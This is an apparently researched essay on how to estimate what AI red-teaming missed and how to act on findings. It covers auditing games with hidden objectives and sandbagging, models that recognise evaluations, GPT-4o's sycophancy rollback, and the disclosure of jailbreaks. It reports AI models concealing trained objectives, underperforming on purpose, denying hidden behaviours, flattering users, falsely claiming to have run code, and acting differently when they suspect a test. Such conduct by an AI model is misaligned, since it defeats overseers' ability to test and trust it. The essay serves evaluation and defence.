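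The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied this reasoning to fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. *STADS* (2018) treats each new path through the program as a new species, and the chance that the next input will reveal one as a measure of the risk that remains if testing stops. A hundred hours into one campaign, a simple estimate of that chance was about 2 in 100 million. At that rate, a fuzzer running 1,000 inputs a second would still find nearly two new paths a day.

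*Assurances in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) defines the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker with no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor finds a flaw the assessor missed. A certifier could set a maximum for this risk and state these assumptions about the attacker on the certificate.

Fuzzing suits the method because researchers can control how the software generates inputs, whereas people in a contest follow leads and copy one another. If someone posts a successful trick and others send in 1,000 more reports of it, the estimate falls from 1.8% to 0.9% although nobody has searched anywhere new. If the organiser pays only for new failures, testers stop reporting repeats and the estimate comes out too high. The estimate can also fall to zero if staff merge the 60 types into ten broad ones, because there may be no one-offs left. An organiser using the method should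 collect repeats, ask testers whose work they had seen, and write the sorting rules before reading the reports.

The shop could also count situations instead of failures. *Blind-Spot Mass* extends the method from situations a system has never encountered to any it has encountered fewer than a chosen number of times. The manager could sort last month's real conversations by subject and check what share were about subjects her testers had tried fewer than five times. If a third were about gift cards and nobody had tested gift cards, she would know to have the testers try those next.

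### Comparing two teams' lists

Another estimate uses two teams that search the same system separately. Suppose Team A finds 40 problems and Team B finds 30, with 12 problems on both lists. Team B found 12 of Team A's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the problems, its 30 findings imply a total of 100. The two teams together found 58 different problems (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are still undiscovered.

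Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. With a standard correction for small numbers, the estimate for the two teams is 97, with a 95% range of about 65 to 129. The range accounts for chance, but it assumes that the teams worked independently and that all problems were equally easy to find. It doesn't account for error if either assumption is wrong.

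The second assumption is almost never true of software. Suppose the system has 30 easy problems and 480 hard ones. Team A finds 20 easy and 20 hard problems, and Team B finds 18 easy and 12 hard. By chance, they would share about 12 easy problems and perhaps one hard one. Their lists would look just like the ones above, so they would estimate a total of about 100 problems when the true number was 510.

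Shared training has the same effect, because it makes the same problems easy for both teams to find. When FAR.AI compared an expert's attacks with random ones, the two sets mostly succeeded at the same weak points. Two teams that rely on the same AI model to generate attacks may be even more alike. If there were another 500 problems that neither team had the access or knowledge to notice, their lists would be the same. Any estimate made from findings covers only what the scope allowed testers to see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources.

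Teams can also overlap too little. If each of two teams specialises in what the other ignores, few of their findings will match, and the estimated total will be too high. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI models with a code scanner sold by the security company Snyk. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, found every case the scanner had reported for several kinds of flaw, but only 8% of the cases of missing resource limits and none for several other kinds. The comparison shows that two testers can have very different chances of noticing the same flaw, although it doesn't show which tool was right, because the scanner's own findings served as the answer key.

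Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, checked the method against a known answer. Two programs replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while the components that carried their logs crashed and restarted, so every log had gaps. A separate ledger held the true number of actions. An estimate that compared the logs with the final state of the system gave a 95% range that contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. (Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of technical problems. If all of those count as misses, the success rate is about 90%.)

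When Theodoro used only the two activity logs, which lost records at the same time, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. In a separate simulation, the range normally contained it about 95% of the time. Raising the losses by a fifth for actions that one of the records couldn't show cut this to 19%, and the range barely widened, so a user would have had no warning. These experiments counted actions rather than flaws, and the live test used a single setup, but the same reasoning applies to choosing teams. Two groups of security engineers with the same training are likely to miss the same things, as the two logs did. An engineer and a complaints handler are a better pair because their gaps are less likely to overlap.

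The overlap estimate is more useful for showing that a search has missed a lot than for showing that it is nearly complete. If two capable teams look in the same places and share hardly any findings, they have probably missed a lot. If they share nearly all their findings, either the search is almost complete or the teams think alike, and comparing their lists won't show which.

### From 10,000 tests to 100 million uses

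When tests produce no failures, a rule from auditing sets the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of tests. For 10,000 tests, that limit is about 0.03%, so 100 million uses of the system could produce anywhere from zero to about 30,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

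The calculation treats the tests as a random sample of future use. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a drug trial, where survival among the participants supports a claim about other patients only if the researchers have defined which patients they mean. Likewise, testers can generalize from an attack success rate only if they have defined the range of attacks it applies to. At the shop, 10,000 replayed conversations could support the 0.03% limit for ordinary customers, but not for a thief.

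When a test finds no harmful behaviour, a developer can learn more by measuring how close the model came to producing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating each question's "elicitation probability", the chance that a model's reply to it contains a particular harmful behaviour. A language model can give different replies to the same question, so a question it refused once may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful reply each time it is asked. Many questions that had seemed harmless had a small chance of getting a harmful reply.

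Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. Suppose the most effective of 100 questions succeeds 1 time in 1,000, or 10⁻³, and the most effective of 1,000 succeeds 1 time in 100, or 10⁻². The tenfold increase in questions has shrunk the size of the exponent from 3 to 2, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase will also shrink it by a third.

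| Number of questions | Size of the exponent | Chance that the most effective question succeeds in one try |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |

The researchers fitted the pattern to the ten most effective questions in each sample. They tested it on Claude models from 2024, using questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% of the forecasts of the single most effective question were that close. The average error for these forecasts was a factor of about 50, so some must have been much further off. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones here, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical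 model.

A forecast that is usually right to within a factor of ten could help a developer decide whether to delay a release. But Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude ahead, and going from 1,000 tests to 100 million uses would require forecasting five. They also assumed that later questions would come from the same source as the test questions and that attackers would not adapt. Researchers must also define the behaviour in advance so that they can recognise it in a reply, which means the method is useful only for risks they have already listed.

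### Planting a flaw

A client can also hide a flaw and see whether the testers find it. The manager could instruct the test copy of the chatbot to promise a refund to anyone who mentions a lawyer. If the explorers miss this, their failure to report other false promises is little evidence that there are none.

With several planted flaws, she can roughly estimate how many others remain. If the testers find eight of ten planted flaws and 24 others, they may have found 80% of the others too, which suggests 30 in all and six still missing. But with only ten planted flaws, finding eight is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the real total could be as high as about 54, even if the planted flaws are typical.

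The best-known experiment of this kind on a language model is the auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the software that scores replies during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. One failure is too few to prove that access made the difference, but it is consistent with outside testers' arguments for more access.

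Auditors did much worse in a harder game. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal workings. They caught one of the two underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

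The team then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. When trained on a single correct answer, the underperforming model they had missed improved sharply, and they identified it. But some harmless models improved too, and the team's final score was two out of five, slightly below what they could expect from tossing coins. Results from one team and so few models don't give a general error rate for auditors. They do show why a planted-flaw test should include some clean systems, because testers who flag every system as flawed will find every planted flaw.

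Researchers have since automated the game so that they can repeat it. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator questions a model and then makes ten guesses. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator used only ordinary chat, and in 58% when it had the best tool. If a client thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and her testers would catch it 35.5% of the time, a report that finds nothing should lower her estimate only to 39%.

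These averages hide big differences between behaviours, so a client who plants only one kind of flaw learns only how well the testers detect that kind. When the investigator could also read transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool, it recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it recognised models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that investigators with the transcripts relied on them too much and explored less for themselves.

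The same check works on an automated judge. The UK AI Security Institute built a monitor to detect cheating by models, and estimated how many cases the monitor missed by running it on examples that staff had already identified by hand. The institute then treated the monitor's counts as minimums.

### Are planted flaws typical?

Planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones for two reasons. Auditors in these games know that something may be wrong, and the investigator in *AuditBench* knows that there is exactly one planted behaviour to find, while real testers don't know how many flaws a model has. Researchers also usually plant a behaviour by briefly training the model on that behaviour alone, which can leave an unusually clear trace inside the model.

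*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) measured how much the training method affects how easily a planted quirk can be found. The researchers used seven methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Tools for examining a model's internal workings revealed some of these quirks far more easily than others. The tools often did worse when the quirk had been mixed into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. They usually did worse still when one model had learned the quirk from another's replies. A tool's success on a typical planted flaw may therefore overstate how well it would find natural ones.

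But planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. A model trained to conceal its behaviour may hide it better than one that acquired the behaviour by accident. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that had worked out for itself that it should underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas theirs had learned to underperform directly. Crude training can also destroy evidence. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a model that had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and so gave auditors no reasons to examine. Among 19 of the models from the previous study, one tool could more easily read the quirks of those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

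We therefore can't say in general whether planted flaws exaggerate or understate a tester's skill. The shop could instead use natural flaws that someone has already found. For example, it could give new testers last spring's version of the chatbot, from before a known fault was fixed, and see whether they rediscover the fault. This would be a fairer test as long as the testers hadn't heard about the fault, although it would still favour the kind of flaw that people have already found.

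*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used both planted and natural flaws. Ten standard attacks could not distinguish models with a planted behaviour from models without it. The researchers then trained each model on blatant examples of the behaviour while letting only a small part of the model change. Models that already had the behaviour picked it up faster.

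The method also worked on a natural flaw in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When the researchers let only 5% of the trainable part change, the behaviour reached 64% of its level under full training. For two behaviours that nobody had found in the model, including lashing out at users, the figure was zero. The method could make a null result on a listed behaviour more convincing, though Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with others in a realistic audit. An auditor still has to think of a behaviour before writing examples of it.

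### Models that suspect a test

Every estimate so far assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. That is reasonable for the shop's order database, but much less so for a capable language model that can tell from the details of a task that it is a test.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suspicion doesn't always show in what a model writes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. In June 2026, Anthropic likewise described test awareness in Mythos 5 as significant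 and "not always verbalized". Testers who discard transcripts containing the word "test" would therefore still have many affected results in their sample.

A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently, but there is some evidence that the suspicion affects behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. Suspecting a test may also make harmful behaviour more likely, since Mythos 5 took harmful actions while reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. So a test that finds harmful behaviour doesn't necessarily underestimate it, but a clean result is hard to trust if the model suspected a test.

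In the worst case, a model would misbehave only when it didn't suspect a test, and it would never suspect one in real use. If it suspected a test in 96% of 10,000 tests, only the other 400 would provide evidence about real use. With no failures in those 400, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.75%, compared with 0.03% if all 10,000 counted, and 100 million uses could include 750,000 failures instead of 30,000. Another 10,000 tests of the same kind would help much less than 1,000 that the model didn't suspect were tests.

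Testers have a few partial remedies for models recognising tests. They can build tests from records of real use, which are harder to recognise as tests than invented scenes. With access to a model's internal workings, they can try to suppress its awareness of being tested, as Apollo Research says testers did with Claude Mythos Preview. They can also check the results against monitoring of real use after release. None of this proves that the remaining tests were convincing, so a report of a clean result should include how often the model suspected a test and how the testers measured that.

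### When to stop

No estimate shows that a search is complete, so the decision to stop depends on what more searching would cost and what harm it might prevent. The client should choose the stopping rule before the search starts. Otherwise it's tempting to stop after a day without new findings and treat that as evidence that little was missed.

When testers attack a known control, they can reasonably stop after spending as much effort as the client expects from the assumed attacker, plus some margin. The shop has already set this limit at six days. If the testers break in on the second day, they should look briefly for different routes and save the remaining time for the retest, rather than spend it repeating the same attack.

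Searching again after a repair is especially important with AI testers, because they tend to stop early. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find flaws in code. In one set of tests in C, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws when each file contained one, but only 46% when each contained nine. Newer models may do better, but a short list from such a tester is poor evidence that the code has few flaws. Removing the flaws it found and running it again is a simple way to check.

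For open search, the one-off count can be used to estimate the cost of finding each new type of failure. If each report costs $80 of testers' time, the contest organiser, with a 1.8% chance of a new type per report, pays about $4,400 for each new type, and the shop, with a 17% chance, pays about $480. The shop should continue if a typical new type would cost it more than $480 in refunds, complaints or harm to customers. This rule works for ordinary failures but not for catastrophic ones, where a single rare type could outweigh all the rest. For those, the client should count severe findings separately and keep searching as long as new ones appear.

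Before concluding that there is nothing left to find, the client should bring in someone with a different background for a fixed time. If the newcomer quickly finds something serious, the first team had run out of ideas and the search should continue. The client also shouldn't stop because testers have found nothing more if those testers missed most of the planted flaws, or while an anomaly remains unexplained. OpenAI's leaders hadn't understood the agents' message board when the evaluations resumed in July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

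Running out of money is also a legitimate reason to stop, as long as the report states it. The shop's exploration ended because the two days were over, when about one report in six still contained something new. If the manager can fund a third day, she should probably spend the money on someone who has never worked in a shop.

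## Acting on what was found

In one of the explorers' 30 reports, a tester posing as a customer asked what the shop would do about a late parcel. The chatbot promised to refund the whole order within three days, but the shop's policy is to refund only the delivery charge. So far this is one odd reply, and the manager has to decide how much more attention it deserves.

### From one odd reply to an audited control

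She first tries to reproduce the false promise. Her staff run the conversation 50 times, because the chatbot's replies vary and one more attempt would prove little. They get the false promise six times, or 12%. If they had never got it, she would have kept the report on file as unconfirmed rather than dismissing it, because a failure that happens 1% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 attempts.

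The 12% applies to one tester's wording. To estimate how often real customers would get a false promise, the staff replay 400 old conversations about late parcels on the test copy and check every reply that mentions money. They find 14 false promises, or 3.5%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 6%. The shop has 3,000 such conversations a year, so roughly 105 customers a year would get a false promise.

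Next she needs a baseline, so she checks 400 emails in which employees answered the same kind of complaint and finds three false promises. If the chatbot and the employees were equally prone to this mistake, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. If the employees had also made 14 false promises, she would have suspected that the refund policy was confusing, and fixing only the chatbot would have left much of the problem in place. For dangerous knowledge, the baseline might be what a person could find without the model, and for an upgrade, it is usually the previous version.

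Severity depends on the worst case as well as the average. If a typical late order costs $60, honouring all 105 promises would cost the shop about $6,300 a year. If it refuses, the loss falls on customers who have already bought a replacement. A dishonest customer could do more damage by choosing an expensive order and asking repeatedly. At 12% per attempt, someone who asks ten times has about a 72% chance of getting a false promise in writing.

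The finding therefore changes two risk models. The manager adds the risk of misleading honest customers to the list as a new domain, and records the dishonest customer as a new route to fraud. Almost none of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored mention this kind of update.

She has software hold any reply that offers money until it has checked the offer against the order and the refund policy, because the chatbot might ignore a simple instruction not to promise refunds. The staff replay the 400 conversations and get no false promises, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.75%. They also check that customers who are owed a full refund can still get one, and the testers try new wordings.

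The retest has to cover the version that customers will use. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI tested it but could not properly check "the effectiveness of the final configuration", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word that the released safeguards worked.

The manager then writes a test that someone else can repeat. It has 100 conversations about late parcels, and the chatbot fails if it makes a single promise that goes beyond the policy. The engineers never see half of the conversations, so they can't adjust the chatbot to pass those. Staff run the test before every upgrade of the language model. The test would catch the original fault 97% of the time, but more often than not it would miss a fault that affected only 0.5% of conversations.

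Finally, she adds a criterion to next year's audit that staff must run the refund test before each upgrade and she must sign the result before customers get the new version. The auditor can check this by comparing the upgrade dates with the signatures, without knowing about the conversation that led to the criterion. The problem found through open search now has a control, a test that attacks the control, and an audit trail.

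### When repeat tests crowd out the search

The explorers found nine types of odd behaviour. Suppose each one leads to a test that takes an hour to run and check, and the shop repeats every test each time the supplier upgrades the model, which is four times a year. The nine tests then take 36 of the 80 hours in the shop's ten days of testing a year. If next year's search finds nine more types, the total rises to 72 hours, leaving one day for attacking the filter, checking the access records and exploring.

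The list would then almost stop growing, because nobody would have time to find anything new. This would look like success, with eighteen tests passed and hardly any new problems found.

Tests are hard to remove because whoever deletes one will be blamed if the old fault returns, while nobody is blamed for a risk that no one looked for. Old tests are also useful because an upgrade can bring back a fault that was already fixed.

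Software can run most of these tests, but people still have to investigate the failures. The manager can also merge tests that check the same control, and run a minor test only once a year after it has passed several times in a row. Above all, she shouldn't let repeat tests take time from the two days set aside for open search.

### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

Repeat tests also produce numbers, which are easier to defend than a tester's impression. In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between numbers and testers' impressions when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

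OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly call it sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

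OpenAI went ahead with the rollout because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial could not have shown whether the testers' unease was justified, because people tend to give good ratings both to a better model and to one that flatters them. Testers could have checked by sending a few hundred messages from mistaken or angry users to both versions and counting how often each one agreed with the user. OpenAI's account mentions no attempt to do this.

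Hindsight can make testers' doubts look more reliable than they were, though. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If testers are uneasy about every release, their unease isn't a reason to stop a particular one. A developer can find out how reliable testers' hunches are by recording them before each release and checking later which were right.

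OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain models early, and to publish known limitations even for small updates.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* objects that a test for sycophancy won't catch other failures that nobody tests for, and calls for a large effort to imagine what those might be. This is a fair criticism of the new test, which checks only for a failure that has already been found. It applies less to the promise to stop a launch on testers' judgement, because testers could notice a failure nobody has named. But the promise will matter only if managers keep it when a launch date is close.

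### Testing as the "last pass"

Interviews suggest that a late red-teaming finding can be very unwelcome. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The interviewees included company employees, contractors, university researchers and an outside expert on a government project.

Testing usually began after the software had been built (described by 11 interviewees), and sometimes just before release (described by four). Ren and colleagues call this treating red-teaming as "the last pass". A serious finding at that stage means expensive changes and a delay, so managers have a reason not to want one. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the defenders should be allowed to win. Another team interrupted the sensors behind a weather-forecasting system and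 generated false disaster reports. The team's leaders first thought the reports might be useful for publicity, but later angrily ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders had no way to repair the weakness.

Other organisations reduced testing to a checklist. The outside expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the government's chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four people each monitored their own set of keywords, and their discussions didn't go beyond those keywords. An engineer at an online retailer said the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant on safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out as long as it wasn't the worst.

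Testers who worked closely with developers also tended to look for the faults the developers expected. Some teams had little standing. One consisted of four part-time interns, and in another project six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. A company building a therapy chatbot did better, arranging for a counsellor to help when a tester showed signs of distress.

These interviews can't show how common such pressure is, because the sample is small, more than half the interviewees had under a year's experience, and some of them recruited others. But the incentive the interviewees describe doesn't depend on the country. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, when changes are easier to make. A client can also decide before the test which findings would delay the release, and give the power to delay it to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

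### Do developers respond to outsiders?

A developer can ignore an outsider's findings more easily than its own staff's. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies act on outsiders' findings. It draws on 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

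The researchers narrowed these to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

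They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% can include findings that companies acted on, because a company that quietly repaired a flaw, or announced the repair without crediting the tester, would count as not responding. Some findings may also have needed no new safeguard. But companies can't easily dismiss the findings as irrelevant, because the researchers used the developers' own frameworks to define a hazard. The figure is good evidence that the public usually can't tell whether a warning led to anything.

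In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises that included red-teaming and rewards for outsiders who report flaws, using what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. The researchers recommend that companies publish what they did to meet each promise, in a form that outsiders can verify.

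Companies can respond quickly and publicly. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which also led to fixes. In both cases the testers were already working with OpenAI, and AISI also works with Anthropic, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Someone without such a relationship may not know where to report an equally good finding.

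The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up. A modest version would require companies to answer each serious finding by a deadline, saying what they changed or why they changed nothing. Companies would still decide what to do, but others could judge their decisions.

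### Reporting a flaw that several developers share

The invented refund may also affect other shops that use the supplier's language model, and models from other developers. A tester will have trouble warning them all. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Where policies did deal with AI flaws, acceptance ranged from 90% for model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) to 17% for hallucinations, with jailbreaks at 27%. An invented refund is a hallucination, so many companies would rule the report out of scope.

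The tester would also have to fill in a different form for each recipient. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems let reporters stay anonymous. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and how and where the reporter had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to free text. The paper found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

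Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that prepares one report for many recipients. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Otherwise the reporter fills in six required fields and any useful optional ones, then chooses recipients from a suggested list of developers, security agencies and incident databases.

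A tester could send the report to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. Its experts review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. The tester then doesn't need to work out which developers share the flaw.

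FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, because a large collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a thief. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

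Companies may also fail to act on the reports they receive. AI Frontiers reports that a researcher emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI think that programmes inviting such reports could strengthen AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But they also warn, according to Professional Security, that a company without the right arrangements may mishandle the reports.

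### Should testers publish the details?

Publishing a flaw lets other developers check their own models and customers take precautions. It also pressures a developer that hasn't responded. But criminals can use the details before anyone has repaired the flaw. When a jailbreak works on several models, a repair by one developer doesn't protect the others' users.

The usual compromise in computer security is that whoever finds a flaw stays silent for a limited time, often a few months, and then publishes. AI Frontiers argues that AI developers have weakened this convention. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and similar weapons require participants to keep their findings confidential, and Anthropic's terms apply even to flaws it has fixed. It is unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. By contrast,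 Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks lets anyone submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

The essay proposes allowing general descriptions of a flaw after it has been repaired or a fixed period has passed, while keeping the full prompts and harmful replies secret. Both writers work in AI safety research, and one runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so they would benefit from looser terms. Still, a general description of a flaw that everyone has repaired seems to pose little danger to the public.

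Some software maintainers now doubt that secrecy gives them much extra time to repair a flaw. In an email discussion that Openwall (2026) published, one argued that if an AI model finds a flaw for one person, it will probably find it for the next person who asks. Another said he now removes unnecessary details and releases the repair without waiting. They were discussing ordinary software, which maintainers can often repair quickly. A weakness in a language model may take longer to fix, so immediate publication could do more harm. But if other people are likely to find the same jailbreak soon, withholding it for long mostly keeps the public and other developers uninformed.

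A sensible default is to notify every affected developer at once and agree on a publication date that no single developer can postpone indefinitely. On that date, the tester publishes which models had the flaw, how serious it was and how long each repair took. The tester keeps the working method private while any widely used model remains vulnerable to serious misuse. There is much less reason to keep the method secret for the invented refund, since a dishonest customer would gain little and other shops could check their chatbots the same day.

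### Questions for a claim that a model "was red-teamed"

A published claim of testing may cover much less than readers assume. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, and found that 68% were internal. Outside work also varies, as OpenAI has outsiders run their own evaluations, review its methods, and try a model on tasks from their field. A methods review can be valuable even if the reviewer never attacks the model.

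Readers can ask:

- What did the testers attack: the model alone, the finished product or the company? Was it the version now in use?
- Were they trying to defeat known controls, looking for unlisted risks, or both?
- Who chose and paid them, and who controlled the report? The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for full editorial control and no payment that depends on the findings.
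- How much time, access and expertise did they have, and how many attempts did they make?
- Could the developer see the test in advance? MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.
- What counted as a failure, who judged it, and how often did it happen?
- Does the report give results both with and without safeguards, as FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends? Without both, a reader can't tell a harmless model from a dangerous one behind a good filter.
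- What did the developer change after each serious finding, and who retested it?
- Which harms, languages and kinds of user did nobody examine?
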